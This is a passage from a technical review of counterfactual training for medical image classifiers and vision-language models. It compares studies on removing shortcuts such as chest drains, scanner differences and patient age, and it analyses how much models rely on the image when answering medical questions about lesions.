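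Text can be rewritten by hand, by rule or by a language model, and the most common error is leaving related details unchanged. Deleting "chest pain" from the first line of a note achieves little if the plan still includes "repeat troponin", a blood test for heart damage. Jordan and Shetty (2025), in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, tried to remove chest pain from a language model's internal representation of the text instead of editing the words. They trained the model to become worse at detecting chest pain while staying good at general language tasks. They call the results promising, but the loss for detecting chest pain fell from 0.627 to 0.53, and a lower loss means better detection. The model probably still represented the symptom, and the researchers list imperfect forgetting as a limitation. They used the method to explain a model's diagnoses, not to train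 a better model.

### Why robust classifiers produce more meaningful edits

To make an image of a healthy eye look diseased, a generator needs a signal for which changes count as disease. The gradient of a disease classifier can provide this signal. But following an ordinary classifier's gradient is almost the same as making an adversarial example, because faint changes can flip the classifier's prediction without adding any lesions.

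Adversarial training makes the classifier resist such changes. Flipping its answer then takes a larger and more organised change, probably to the features that distinguish diseased eyes from healthy ones. This is why its gradient tends to point towards changes a doctor would recognise.

Ilanchezian and colleagues combined such a gradient with their diffusion model, which creates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. They took a real photograph, ran the noise-adding process halfway, and then removed the noise. At each removal step, the diffusion model steered the image towards a realistic retina, the classifier towards the chosen diagnosis, and the distance penalty towards the original photograph.

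When an ordinary classifier guided the edits, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. Training on those images with the label "diseased" would break the basic assumption, because the eyes still looked healthy. Edits guided by a robust classifier added clear lesions resembling small haemorrhages and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels). But the robust classifier was worse at diagnosis, with a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary one. The researchers therefore kept the robust classifier's gradient within a limited angle of the ordinary classifier's, a technique called cone projection.

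They tested this combined version on six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, who saw three photographs at a time and had to pick out the edited one. The participants were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of the images made by an older method that used a robust classifier but no diffusion model, and those images often had artificial-looking blood vessels painted over the lesions. A robust classifier alone is therefore not enough to make an edit look real. The participants did not judge edits guided by the ordinary classifier alone, so the evidence that a robust classifier makes edits more meaningful comes from comparing images side by side.

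An image can look real and still have the wrong label, so five ophthalmologists also graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs for disease that needs referral. They agreed with the intended label for 81% of the real images and 78% of the edited ones. The similar rates are encouraging, but the researchers had chosen edited images that more than five participants had already mistaken for real. The sample was also so small that the true rates could still differ considerably.

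The method worked less well on optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists picked out 66.7% of the scans edited to look normal. In scans of advanced disease, the edit often filled the abnormal cavities with plausible tissue but did not restore the normal thickness of the retina. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest adding edited images to training sets, but they did not train a diagnostic model on them.

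### Choosing the edit that the model handles worst

Edits made once, before training, may include many that the model already handles well. The adversarial version searches for the permitted edit that causes the current model the most trouble, trains on it, and searches again. In the notation used for adversarial training, the aim becomes

min over θ of E [ max over permitted edits e of L(f(e(x); θ), yₑ) ]

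where e(x) is the edited case and yₑ is its correct label. The structure is the same as before, but a set of meaningful edits has replaced the pixel noise, and the label now depends on the edit. Researchers have published several methods that follow this idea, with important differences in what they edit and how they use the result.

In *CAT*, Luu and Inoue (2023) introduced "Counterfactual Adversarial Training", a method for language models in general. They objected that earlier adversarial training did not guarantee that its examples were minimally edited or that they changed the model's prediction. They hypothesized that examples with both properties would make models more robust, and used counterfactual explanations to produce them. According to Altmeyer and colleagues, the method generates these examples for training texts about which the model is uncertain.

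An edit can be minimal and flip a model's prediction without showing which label is correct. Changing "no chest pain at rest" to "chest pain at rest" may flip the prediction, and it should. The prediction may also flip when "chest pain" becomes "chest discomfort", though it usually shouldn't. Using such edits on clinical notes would need a reliable way to tell which ones should change the label.

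#### ZOOM: semantic edits of images

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, developed ZOOM, which looks for combinations of visible features that mislead an image classifier. A user lists features in words, such as "beard" or "pale skin". CLIP, a model that matches images with text, helps translate each word into a direction in which an image generator can change a face. ZOOM then adjusts the strength of each change, within a fixed limit, to minimise

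α × (distance from the opposite prediction) + β × (change in image structure) + γ × (change in CLIP's answer)

The α term pushes the classifier towards a wrong prediction. The β term preserves the general structure of the image, and the γ term is meant to preserve the true label. If the classifier detects glasses, for example, CLIP's prediction of whether the person wears glasses should stay the same.

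To test ZOOM, the researchers trained an age classifier on 20,200 faces, in which 10,000 of the 10,100 people with a fringe were young. The fringe plays the same role here as the portable scanner, and ZOOM correctly ranked the fringe as the feature that most influenced the classifier.

For training, ZOOM generates a batch of misleading faces, the classifier trains on them together with real photographs, and the cycle repeats. In the table, "resisted" means the classifier kept its original answer after 25 or 100 steps of searching for a misleading edit. Each cell compares ordinary training with training on ZOOM's edits.

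| Classifier | Accuracy on real photographs | Resisted, 25 steps | Resisted, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 86.1% → 86.3% | 19.5% → 97.4% | 9.0% → 95.7% |
| Big lips | 74.4% → 75.4% | 14.1% → 99.2% | 5.9% → 88.9% |

The gains are large, but the test used the same editing method as the training, so they provide little evidence about features that ZOOM cannot edit. The labels are also a weakness, because ZOOM gives each edited face the label the classifier predicted for the unedited one. The lips classifier misclassified one in four real photographs, so if the generated faces were as hard to classify, about a quarter of its training labels were wrong.

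In a follow-up, *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) let the search find its own features instead of using a list. When they tested a classifier of perceived gender without the CLIP term, which protects the label, the search made the easiest change, which was to the person's apparent gender. Training on such an image with the old label would teach the classifier to ignore the feature it is supposed to detect. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem, called excessive invariance, in digit classifiers.

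Luo and colleagues worked with faces, animals and other everyday images, so their results are not evidence about clinical tasks. Using the method in medicine would also require replacing CLIP with a model that can detect whether an edited X-ray still shows pneumonia. A model that could do this reliably for every edit would already have much of the ability the training is supposed to produce.

#### Counterfactual Training

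Altmeyer and colleagues wanted models whose counterfactual explanations are realistic and possible to act on, and robustness was a by-product. Their method uses one search for two purposes. For example, if a model sorts patients into high and low risk, the search starts with a high-risk patient's record and changes it step by step until the model classifies it as low risk.

- An early version of the record, in which no value has moved by as much as ε, becomes an adversarial example. It keeps the label "high risk".
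- The final version, which the model classifies as low risk, becomes a counterfactual. The training compares it with a real low-risk patient.

The loss for training has four terms:

L(f(x), y) + λ₁ × [s(x_c) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ × L(f(x_a), y) + λ₃ × [s(x_c)² + s(x⁺)²]

Here x is an ordinary training case with label y, x_a is the adversarial example with its original label, x_c is the counterfactual, and x⁺ is a real case from the target class. s is the model's raw score for the target class, before conversion to a probability. The λ values set the weight of each term.

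The first term is ordinary training, and the λ₂ term is adversarial training. The λ₁ term raises the model's score for the real low-risk patient and lowers it for the counterfactual. The two effects balance out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases. The λ₃ term stops the scores from growing without limit.

The method treats the counterfactual as an imitation that has to become more convincing, never as a correctly labelled patient. This avoids the need for a new label, but it means the method is not counterfactual training in the sense of learning the right answer for an altered case.

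The researchers tested small neural networks on nine datasets, none of them clinical: four artificial ones, four tables about income, housing and credit, and one set of handwritten digit images. On the real-world data, they attacked the models with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD, using perturbation budgets up to 0.1. In some cases the accuracy of ordinarily trained models fell almost to zero, while models with the new training stayed much more accurate. Accuracy on clean data was largely unaffected, except for a substantial drop on one credit dataset. The researchers suspect that the ordinary model scored higher there because it relied on meaningless associations.

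Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary model is easy to beat, and they do not claim to outperform dedicated defences. In a more informative comparison, they removed one part of the loss at a time. The adversarial term and the λ₁ term each improved robustness alone, and the full loss gave the most consistent results. The tests do not show whether this would hold for large networks and medical scans.

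The method can also reduce a model's reliance on a chosen feature, by exempting that feature when the counterfactual is compared with the real case. With age exempted, one credit model's measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero, but another's rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The researchers warn that other features can act as proxies for the exempted one. A further difficulty in medicine is that age is often real evidence. Richens and colleagues' elderly smoker with chest pain is more likely to have angina than a teenager with the same symptoms, and a model that has learned to ignore age cannot take that into account.

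## What has counterfactual training gained for medical image classifiers?

Counterfactual training has made some medical image classifiers less dependent on shortcuts and more accurate on rarely used scanners. Accuracy on ordinary test images has improved much less, and there is still little evidence from other hospitals.

Three methods published between 2022 and 2024 use counterfactual images in quite different ways. Xia, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Augmentation*, added artificially aged brain scans to the training data of an Alzheimer's classifier. Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *ACAT*, used counterfactual images to show a classifier where to look. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, paired X-rays and mammograms with versions that appear to come from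 another scanner. The three groups also tested different kinds of reliability, and a gain in one row of this table is no evidence of a gain in another:

| Kind of reliability | Xia and colleagues | Fontanella and colleagues | Roschewitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Rare scanners | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
| Datasets from other hospitals | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
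| Subgroups | Age groups | Sizes of stroke | Women and men |
| Adversarial attacks | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The main objection to such results is that the gains may not come from the counterfactual content. Edited images enlarge the training set, and many kinds of extra images can help a network that has few to learn from. Edited images can also act as regularisation, making it harder for the network to memorise its training cases. A fair control therefore uses the same number of extra images, or a similar amount of regularisation, without counterfactuals.

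### Finding shortcuts with edited X-rays

Edited images can also be used to test a classifier rather than train it. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a pneumothorax classifier recognises the trapped air or the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. This requires X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax. The real test set had only 16, so the researchers made 628 more by erasing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain.

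An image generator tends to erase both because they usually appear together in its training data. The researchers therefore marked one region of each X-ray to edit and another to keep. At every generation step, the instruction to remove the disease applies only inside the first region, and the program undoes any change inside the second. The rest of the image can adjust slightly so that no seam appears around the edit.

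They ran a similar test on COVID-19 classifiers, erasing signs of the disease from X-rays but keeping marks that reveal where each X-ray came from. The classifiers should label all the edited X-rays negative.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, positive and negative cases from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, both from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
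| Pneumothorax, trained on data where drains and disease go together | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline the disease and the drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The first COVID-19 classifier had learned to tell the two sources apart. The second classifier in each pair is a check on the editing, because it should also have failed if the edits had simply damaged the images.

A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax has learned to recognise patients whom doctors have already treated. Missing a pneumothorax in a patient who has no drain yet would be more dangerous than a false alarm, but this test includes no such patients, so it measures only false alarms.

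The same approach works for models that outline the lungs. Adding a pacemaker to healthy X-rays lowered the Dice score of a model trained on mostly healthy patients from 0.974 to 0.850. The score of a model trained on more varied patients fell from 0.955 to 0.873, so varied training data reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

Standard accuracy figures can fail to reveal a shortcut. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) planted a link between pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the direction from which staff took the X-ray. The link is plausible, since patients with severe effusion are often too ill to stand for the usual view. As the researchers strengthened the link in ten steps, the share of effusion predictions that changed when they edited only the view rose from 11% to 47%. The AUROC on real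 images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

### Steering edits towards the classifier's mistakes

Xia and colleagues had a generator that could redraw a brain scan as it might look at another age. They assumed that a change of age does not change whether the person has Alzheimer's disease, so each edited image kept its label. Their method follows the general training loop for counterfactual examples, but the search adjusts only one number, the target age a:

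1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way and pick the 100 training images with the largest loss.
2. Give each image a random target age between the patient's real age and 90.
3. Change the age in the direction that raises the loss, a ← a + γ × ∂L/∂a, where γ is the step size, and keep it between 60 and 90.
4. Generate the images at their new ages, and train the classifier on them together with the original images.
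5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for five rounds in all.

The generator stays fixed. When the researchers let it change to fool the classifier, it produced unrealistic brain images, and the classifier became much less accurate.

The data were MRI scans of 380 people with Alzheimer's disease and 380 without. A small VGG-type network classified single slices, and the 9,600 test slices correspond to 160 scans. In the table, "hard" images are those with the largest loss, and "steered" ages are those chosen to increase that loss.

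| Training | Extra images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Accuracy, healthy people aged 80–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 88.4% | 94.5% | 70.7% |
| Random images, random ages | 500 synthetic | 87.0% | 90.6% | 73.8% |
| Misclassified images repeated | 2,184 real | 89.2% | 92.4% | 80.1% |
| Hard images, random ages | 500 synthetic | 89.5% | 93.3% | 80.4% |
| Random images, steered ages | 500 synthetic | 90.6% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
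| Hard images, steered ages (full method) | 500 synthetic | 91.1% | 94.5% | 83.4% |

Extra data alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the same number of synthetic images lowered accuracy when the researchers chose them at random and raised it when they steered the ages. But repeating misclassified real images, which doesn't require a generator, achieved about three quarters of the gain for the oldest healthy people.

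The full method reduced false alarms but did not find more people with Alzheimer's disease. Specificity rose from about 82% to 88%, while sensitivity stayed at 94.5%. The improvement is real, not just the effect of a higher threshold for a positive result, but it is small. A gain of 2.7 percentage points corresponds to about four of the 160 scans, and the researchers give no margin of error.

Ordinary augmentation, which rotates, shifts, scales and flips the training images, reduced accuracy to 71.6%. This comparison makes the counterfactual method look better than it should, because the researchers had aligned every scan to a standard template. The test set therefore contained no tilted brains, and training on them was unhelpful. Flipping alone gave 87.8% accuracy, almost the same as no augmentation. The journal version of *Adversarial counterfactual augmentation* acknowledges that other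 conventional techniques might help and suggests combining them with the counterfactual method.

The gain was larger when the training data contained a deliberate shortcut. In a separate training set, everyone with Alzheimer's disease was between 60 and 75 and everyone healthy was between 75 and 90, so a classifier could use younger age as a sign of disease. With ordinary training, accuracy was 67.0% overall and 45.7% for older people with the disease. The full method raised these figures to 79.0% and 75.8%. Using random ages raised overall accuracy to 75.0%, while repeating misclassified images raised it to 67.9%, because the training set had no images of older people with the disease to repeat.

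This comparison was not quite even, since the generators were trained on the full training set, which included older people with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it. The counterfactual images therefore added information that the other methods lacked. The researchers also knew that age was the shortcut, whereas a hospital would have to discover this first.

### Turning edits into attention maps

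ACAT does not train the classifier on edited images, so it is not counterfactual training in the strict sense. It uses the edits to mark the parts of a scan that matter:

1. Train an ordinary classifier f, and an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a scan x into a code E(x) and reconstructs a scan D(z) from any code z.
2. Starting from the scan's own code, take 20 steps that reduce L(f(D(z)), target class) + 100 × ‖z − E(x)‖₁. The first part pushes the reconstructed scan towards another diagnosis, and the second penalises moving far from the original code.
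3. Subtract the resulting scan from the original. Large differences form a map of the regions that matter most to the classifier.
4. Train a second classifier that receives both the scan and its map.

The search changes the image's code rather than its pixels, because changing pixels directly could produce an ordinary adversarial example. A new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the program makes one counterfactual for a positive diagnosis and one for a negative, then averages the two resulting maps.

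The second classifier converts the map into a mask S with values between 0 and 1, then uses it to adjust the image features F at each location: output = F + F × S. Features stay unchanged where the mask is 0 and double where it is 1. The classifier does this at three depths to capture both fine detail and larger structures.

Fontanella and colleagues tested ACAT on detecting stroke lesions and which side they were on in brain CT scans, and on detecting signs of COVID-19 in lung CT scans. Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.6% for the brain scans and from 67.7% to 70.8% for the lung scans. The lung result is uncertain because the ordinary classifier's spread across runs was 3.5 points, larger than the 3.1-point gain.

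The average for the brain scans includes both gains and losses. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 30.2% for the smallest infarcts (areas of tissue that have lost their blood supply), but fell for the two largest sizes, from 72.1% to 68.7% and from 87.7% to 84.9%. The researchers point out that people can easily see large lesions. This is reassuring if a doctor promptly reads every scan, but less so if the model determines which scans the doctor reads first.

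In one control, the researchers randomly dropped image features during training, a common form of regularisation. Accuracy fell below the ordinary classifier's, so ACAT's gain on the brain scans is not just an effect of random regularisation. In a second control, they replaced the counterfactual map with an ordinary gradient-based saliency map, and accuracy was still 72.2%. The counterfactual part therefore added about 0.4 points, less than the spread between runs. Most of the measured gain seems to come from giving the network a map at all.

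Fontanella and colleagues also describe ACAT as more robust to changes in the input. To test this, they added random noise and measured how much the network's internal signals varied. They did not report accuracy on the noisy scans, and they did not try adversarial attacks, which are a much harder test than random noise.

### Pairing images across scanners

Roschewitz and colleagues changed an earlier stage of training, in which a network learns from images without diagnoses. In contrastive learning, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for two versions of the same image and different for unrelated images. For a matching pair i and j, the loss in the widely used method SimCLR is

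−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here z is an image's list of numbers, sim measures how similar two lists are, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum covers every other image in the batch. The loss is low when the matching pair is much more alike than the unrelated pairs.

SimCLR usually makes the two versions by cropping an image or changing its contrast. The new method, CF-SimCLR, pairs a real image with a generated version that looks as if it were taken on another scanner, then applies the usual changes to both. This directly teaches the network to ignore differences between scanners. Afterwards, the researchers trained it on only real, labelled images to make diagnoses.

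The tests covered pneumonia detection on chest X-rays and breast density classification on mammograms. Two of the five datasets supplied the images for contrastive learning, and the other three came from elsewhere. One scanner produced about 90% of the mammograms in the main dataset, so that dataset was useful for testing the models on images from rarer scanners.

CF-SimCLR outperformed SimCLR on all the chest X-ray datasets and on most mammography scanners. The gains were largest with few labelled images and on scanners that were rare in the training data. A version based on DINO-v2, a different contrastive method, also gained on rare scanners and almost closed the gap between the two X-ray scanners in the main dataset. However, on one outside X-ray dataset, this version did slightly worse than ordinary DINO-v2 when the researchers trained only a final classification layer with a quarter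 or all of the labels.

The study has the most informative control of the three. The researchers trained another network on the same generated images, but as independent examples instead of pairs. It improved on ordinary SimCLR for only some scanners, and CF-SimCLR outperformed it in every setting. So the benefit came mainly from pairing images of the same patient rather than from the extra data. With DINO, the advantage over this control was less consistent, and it disappeared on the outside mammograms and when the researchers retrained the whole network on chest X-rays.

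In another experiment, the researchers edited the patient's apparent sex instead of the scanner. SimCLR had been less accurate at detecting pneumonia in women. Training on the new pairs improved results for both women and men on all three chest X-ray datasets, at most amounts of labelled data.

These gains are in handling particular, known differences between images. The method also depends on realistic edits, and a classifier trained to recognise scanners attributed only 80% of the edited mammograms to the intended scanner. Breast density matters for estimating cancer risk, but the mammography tests did not measure whether the network missed fewer cancers.

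### Training on edited X-rays since 2025

Newer generators can make more specific edits to chest X-rays. In *PRISM* (2025), for example, the generator removed a medical device from an X-ray. The original classifier still labeled the device as present, but a classifier retrained on edited X-rays correctly labeled it as absent. Success on edited images may not carry over to real ones.

To remove the shortcut they had planted, Xing and colleagues added copies of the X-rays to the training data with the view switched and the effusion label kept. This is similar to the portable scanner example. When the planted link between view and effusion was strongest, switching the view changed 59.3% of the untreated classifier's predictions, but only 11.5% after counterfactual training. They also tried duplicating the rare combinations of view and effusion, and ordinary augmentation with cropping, rotation,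 colour changes and erased patches. Neither method kept the rate of changed predictions close to that of an unbiased classifier at every strength of the link.

This supports the idea that the content of the edits matters. Gurram also found that, in question-answering models, naturally healthy images with the same share of "absent" answers did not reproduce the benefit of edited ones. However, the X-ray study used an artificial bias and the same kind of edit for both training and testing. The edits were also not perfectly isolated. After edits that changed the view, an automatic classifier found the original effusion status in only 72.6% of images, though some of the mismatches may be classifier errors.

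In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested their classifier on X-rays from other hospitals. Their generator adds a finding described in words, such as a lung mass, to an existing X-ray. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings the researchers kept in the study, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so their realism rating may be too high.

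The researchers first used the edits to test four existing models. Adding one finding raised the predicted probability of others, which suggests that the models were partly detecting general illness rather than the specific disease. Some of the increase was justified, because the generator often added an enlarged heart that was not part of the requested edit.

They then trained a classifier on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. Its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher in internal tests than that of an existing model trained only on real X-rays from the same source. In external tests, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of six findings. Models trained on much larger collections of real X-rays still did better on the external data.

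The external results are encouraging, but this comparison cannot show that the counterfactual content caused the gain. The new classifier was trained on about three times as many images. Its generator was also trained on a large collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, so the synthetic images may have carried information from that collection. The synthetic training images were also made from generated healthy X-rays rather than real patients' scans. A control with the same number of generated but unpaired X-rays would help separate these explanations.

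The training also introduced an error. Each edit added only one requested finding, and the classifier learned to underestimate a finding when another was present. Cooke and colleagues describe the effect as slight and suggest adding several findings to the same image. The effect could matter most in critically ill patients, who may have fluid in the lungs, pneumonia and an enlarged heart at the same time.

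## Does counterfactual training make vision-language models rely on the image?

A vision-language model can answer from the wording of the question, which an image classifier doesn't receive. In the standard medical question datasets, a question that names a finding usually comes with an image that shows it, so a model asked "Is there a polyp?" can say "yes" and usually be right without using the image. Counterfactual training can greatly reduce this reliance on wording, but the best evidence comes from one preprint, and the model it describes missed every pneumothorax in an external test.

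Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, found that accuracy on medical questions can depend little on the image. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters answered 56.5% of 400 medical questions correctly with the right image and 43.5% with a blank grey one. In another test, they replaced each image with a similar-looking one, and accuracy fell by 48 to 61 percentage points on general tasks but by at most 6.5 points on medical ones. This difference may be partly because scans of the same body part look alike, so the replacement may support the same answer.

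Many tests for false findings keep the image and change the question, for example by asking about a disease the patient doesn't have. A model may correctly answer "no" based on the question's wording rather than the image. To find out whether an answer depends on the image, researchers have to change the image while asking the same question.

### How Gurram altered the images

Gurram did this in a single-author preprint of November 2026. Each test case with a lesion came in several versions, all with the same question:

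- **Original image.** The correct answer is "present".
- **Erased lesion.** An inpainting tool fills in the lesion and a margin of five pixels around it. The correct answer is now "absent".
- **Matched control edit.** The same tool fills a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the tissue. The lesion is intact, so the answer is still "present".

The test also included unedited healthy images, which reveal whether a model outputs "absent" only when it detects editing. Some images were too blurred or noisy to read, or showed the wrong part of the body. For these, the correct response is to request a better image.

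The main test had 219 cases with a lesion and 288 healthy ones, from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, brain MRI and a mixed collection of CT and MRI scans. Gurram used two editing tools for training and kept two others for testing only: TELEA, an older method that smooths the surrounding colours into the gap, and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The model, MedScope-4B, has 4 billion parameters and is based on the openly available Qwen3.5-4B. Gurram did not change the part that processes images, and trained the language part in three stages. The first used 16,000 altered and unaltered views, the second used the model's own best answers, and the third mixed in ordinary medical questions.

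### The Evidence Sensitivity Gap

A model that always answered "absent" would never report an erased lesion, so that rate alone is a poor measure. Gurram's main measure, the Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG), subtracts the denials that the control edit produces:

ESG = P(absent or refer | lesion erased) − P(absent or refer | control edit)

"Refer" means the model passes the case to a clinician. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that gives every image the same answer scores 0.

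If a model denies the lesion in 90% of erased images and 15% of control images, its ESG is 0.75. A version that is more cautious about reporting lesions, with denial rates of 95% and 20%, also scores 0.75. For every 100 images of each kind, it reports five fewer erased lesions and misses five more real ones. This pattern would be expected if only the answer threshold had moved.

ESG still depends partly on the threshold. If the threshold shifted so far that the same model denied everything, its ESG would drop to 0, even if its internal scores still ranked the images correctly. Gurram therefore also calculated the AUROC for separating erased images from control images.

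### Results on the main test

Gurram compared MedScope-4B with nine frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) and several open models. All of them could zoom in and adjust the contrast. "Intact lesions" in the table covers both the original images and the control edits.

| Model | Erased lesions reported | Healthy images called diseased | Intact lesions answered correctly | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
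| MedScope-4B | 9.6% | 7.6% | 84.9% | 0.758 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, its starting point | 42.0% | 19.4% | 75.8% | 0.338 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1% | 9.0% | 87.4% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.9% | 23.6% | 86.3% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9% | 27.8% | 88.6% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 27.8% | 86.8% | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5% | 24.7% | 14.4% | 0.146 |

The other five frontier models fell between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash on erased lesions and on ESG. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported even fewer erased lesions than MedScope-4B, but only because it denied nearly everything, including most real lesions.

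Changing the instructions made little difference. Gurram tried changes such as a cautious prompt, solved examples and more room to reason on three of the frontier models, but in a subset of 150 cases they still reported 37% to 66% of the erased lesions as present.

MedScope-4B did have an advantage, because it was trained on edited images from the same public collections. On 125 cases, its ESG was 0.752 with a familiar editing tool, but 0.664 and 0.640 with two unfamiliar ones, TELEA and Stable Diffusion. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the frontier models, scored 0.536, 0.560 and 0.392 on the same cases, so MedScope-4B's lead shrank with TELEA but not with Stable Diffusion. MedScope-4B's ESG also varied widely by image type, at 0.95 in colonoscopy but 0.51 on chest X-rays. For the smallest quarter of lesions it was 0.545.

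In the table, Gemini 4 Argon reported findings in 9.0% of healthy images and 41.1% of erased ones. This gap is hard to explain by the question alone, because a model that ignored the image would report findings about equally often in both groups. The groups contain different mixes of scans, which may account for part of the gap. The erased images may also still have shown something.

### What physicians saw in the erased images

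Two trainee physicians, each with one year of training, checked Gurram's edits by each reading 128 of the test images. They could barely tell edited from unedited images, so the edits looked natural. But in 35 of 64 readings (54.7%) of images from which the finding had been erased, they said it was present, which is above the 10% limit Gurram had set in advance.

The physicians also reported findings in 23 of 64 readings of healthy images (36%), about 19 points below the 54.7% for erased images. Much of the 54.7% may therefore be false alarms. Colonoscopy was the only source where they reported findings about as often in erased images (3 of 12 readings) as in healthy ones (2 of 12). That result is encouraging, but it is based on only six erased images.

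Gurram then compared the models' answers with the physicians' readings of the same images. The frontier models reported a finding 26% of the time when neither physician saw one in the erased image, and 82% of the time when the physicians still did. So some of the frontier models' "errors" were probably correct readings of disease that the tool had failed to remove. The 26% comes from only ten images and has an uncertainty range of 10% to 42%. The rate on all 83 erased polyps was 45%, so the models do rely on the question, but the headline range of 41% to 62% probably overstates how much.

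The same doubt applies to MedScope-4B's 9.6%. It reported none of the ten cleanly erased findings, but also only 4 of the 13 that physicians still saw. For four of those 13 images, the question was "Is there an abnormality?", so "yes" would also be correct if the image showed any other abnormality. Counterfactual training relies on the new label being right, and here the label "absent" may have taught the model to disregard real signs of disease, which is worse than a false alarm in a critical case. Gurram acknowledges the risk and has begun a larger study with fully qualified radiologists and endoscopists.

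### Which part of the training mattered

Gurram repeated the first training stage with different components, and also with MedGemma 1.5 4B, a medical model. "Counterfactual views" are the edited images.

| Training | Erased lesions reported | Intact lesions answered correctly | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterfactual views (three runs) | 13.2% | 87.1% | 0.741 |
| Without them (three runs) | 67.6% | 95.5% | 0.279 |
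| Without them, but with as many "absent" answers (one run) | 73.5% | 94.5% | 0.215 |
| MedGemma, with counterfactual views | 7.8% | 80.6% | 0.721 |
| MedGemma, without them | 57.5% | 94.7% | 0.374 |

The benefit disappeared when the same share of "absent" answers came from naturally healthy images instead of erased ones (third row). The erased images therefore do more than teach a model to say "absent" more often. The MedGemma result makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to one model.

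Training on counterfactual views also lowered accuracy on intact lesions by about 8 percentage points, and by 14 points for MedGemma. A hospital most concerned about missed disease might not accept this loss, even though the models make far fewer false reports.

The control edits made the model less likely to treat traces of editing as a sign that a lesion was absent. After a TELEA edit elsewhere in the image, the model denied intact lesions 43.2% of the time without control edits and 16.0% with them. Gurram also tried pasting lesions into healthy images, but this did not help. The rate was still 43.2% without control edits, and with them it was 23.2% rather than 16.0%.

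A model could still learn to answer "absent" whenever the usual site of a lesion has been edited. To test for this, Gurram edited a ring of tissue two pixels outside the lesion. With the familiar tool, the model missed 7.7% of the lesions it had previously found, compared with 4.2% after an edit further away. With TELEA the figures were 20.3% and 12.6%, and most of the misses after a ring edit were on chest X-rays. The untrained model showed a similar difference between near and distant edits, so Gurram found no clear sign of a location shortcut. But counterfactual training made the model roughly twice as likely to miss a lesion after an edit with an unfamiliar tool anywhere in the image.

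### Did the model learn to see more?

Counterfactual training probably doesn't make vision-language models rely on the image. Gurram trained simple classifiers on the model's internal signals, before and after counterfactual training, to distinguish erased lesions from intact ones with a ring edit. The best AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.90 after counterfactual training, and from 0.83 to 0.85 with TELEA inpainting.

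Before counterfactual training, the model therefore already had most of the relevant information but used it poorly. Erasing a lesion cut its odds of answering "present" by a factor of about 36, while a control edit hardly changed them, but the drop was often too small to outweigh the influence of the question. Counterfactual training made the answers depend much more on the image. It did not help the model find lesions it could not detect before, and the trained model still missed 15% to 20% of real lesions in unedited images.

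Gurram tried to improve the results with twelve other versions of the training or the system, including rewards for good decisions, a loss that penalised inconsistent answers, training the image-processing part of the model, and teams of models that checked each other. Gurram reports that all of them mainly moved the answer threshold.

One version replaced the counterfactual views with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. On a new set of outside cases, this version reported fewer erased lesions than the standard first stage (12.9% compared with 20.0%), but it also found fewer real ones (48.5% compared with 58.7%). Its ESG was similar, at 0.355 compared with 0.381. The consistency loss had the opposite effect, helping the model find more lesions but raising false reports on healthy images in the main test from 7.9% to 13.1%.

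Gurram also tested 270 rules for turning model outputs into decisions, such as referring a case when confidence is low. None met the criteria set in advance. The best rule based on stored outputs cut reports of erased lesions from 11.2% to 3.9%, but it also lowered correct answers on intact lesions from 77.3% to 72.7%.

There is a mathematical reason why such rules can do only so much. Let S be everything the rule knows about an image, such as the model's confidence. Then

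ESG ≤ TV(P(S | lesion erased), P(S | control edit))

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two groups of images assign to any set of values of S. Suppose a model gives only high or low confidence that a lesion is present, and that confidence is low for 70% of erased images and 20% of control images. The distance is 0.5. Denying every lesion with low confidence achieves an ESG of 0.5, and no other rule based on that confidence can do better. A rule can still be useful, because referring doubtful cases may prevent harm, but it cannot recover information that the model never supplied.

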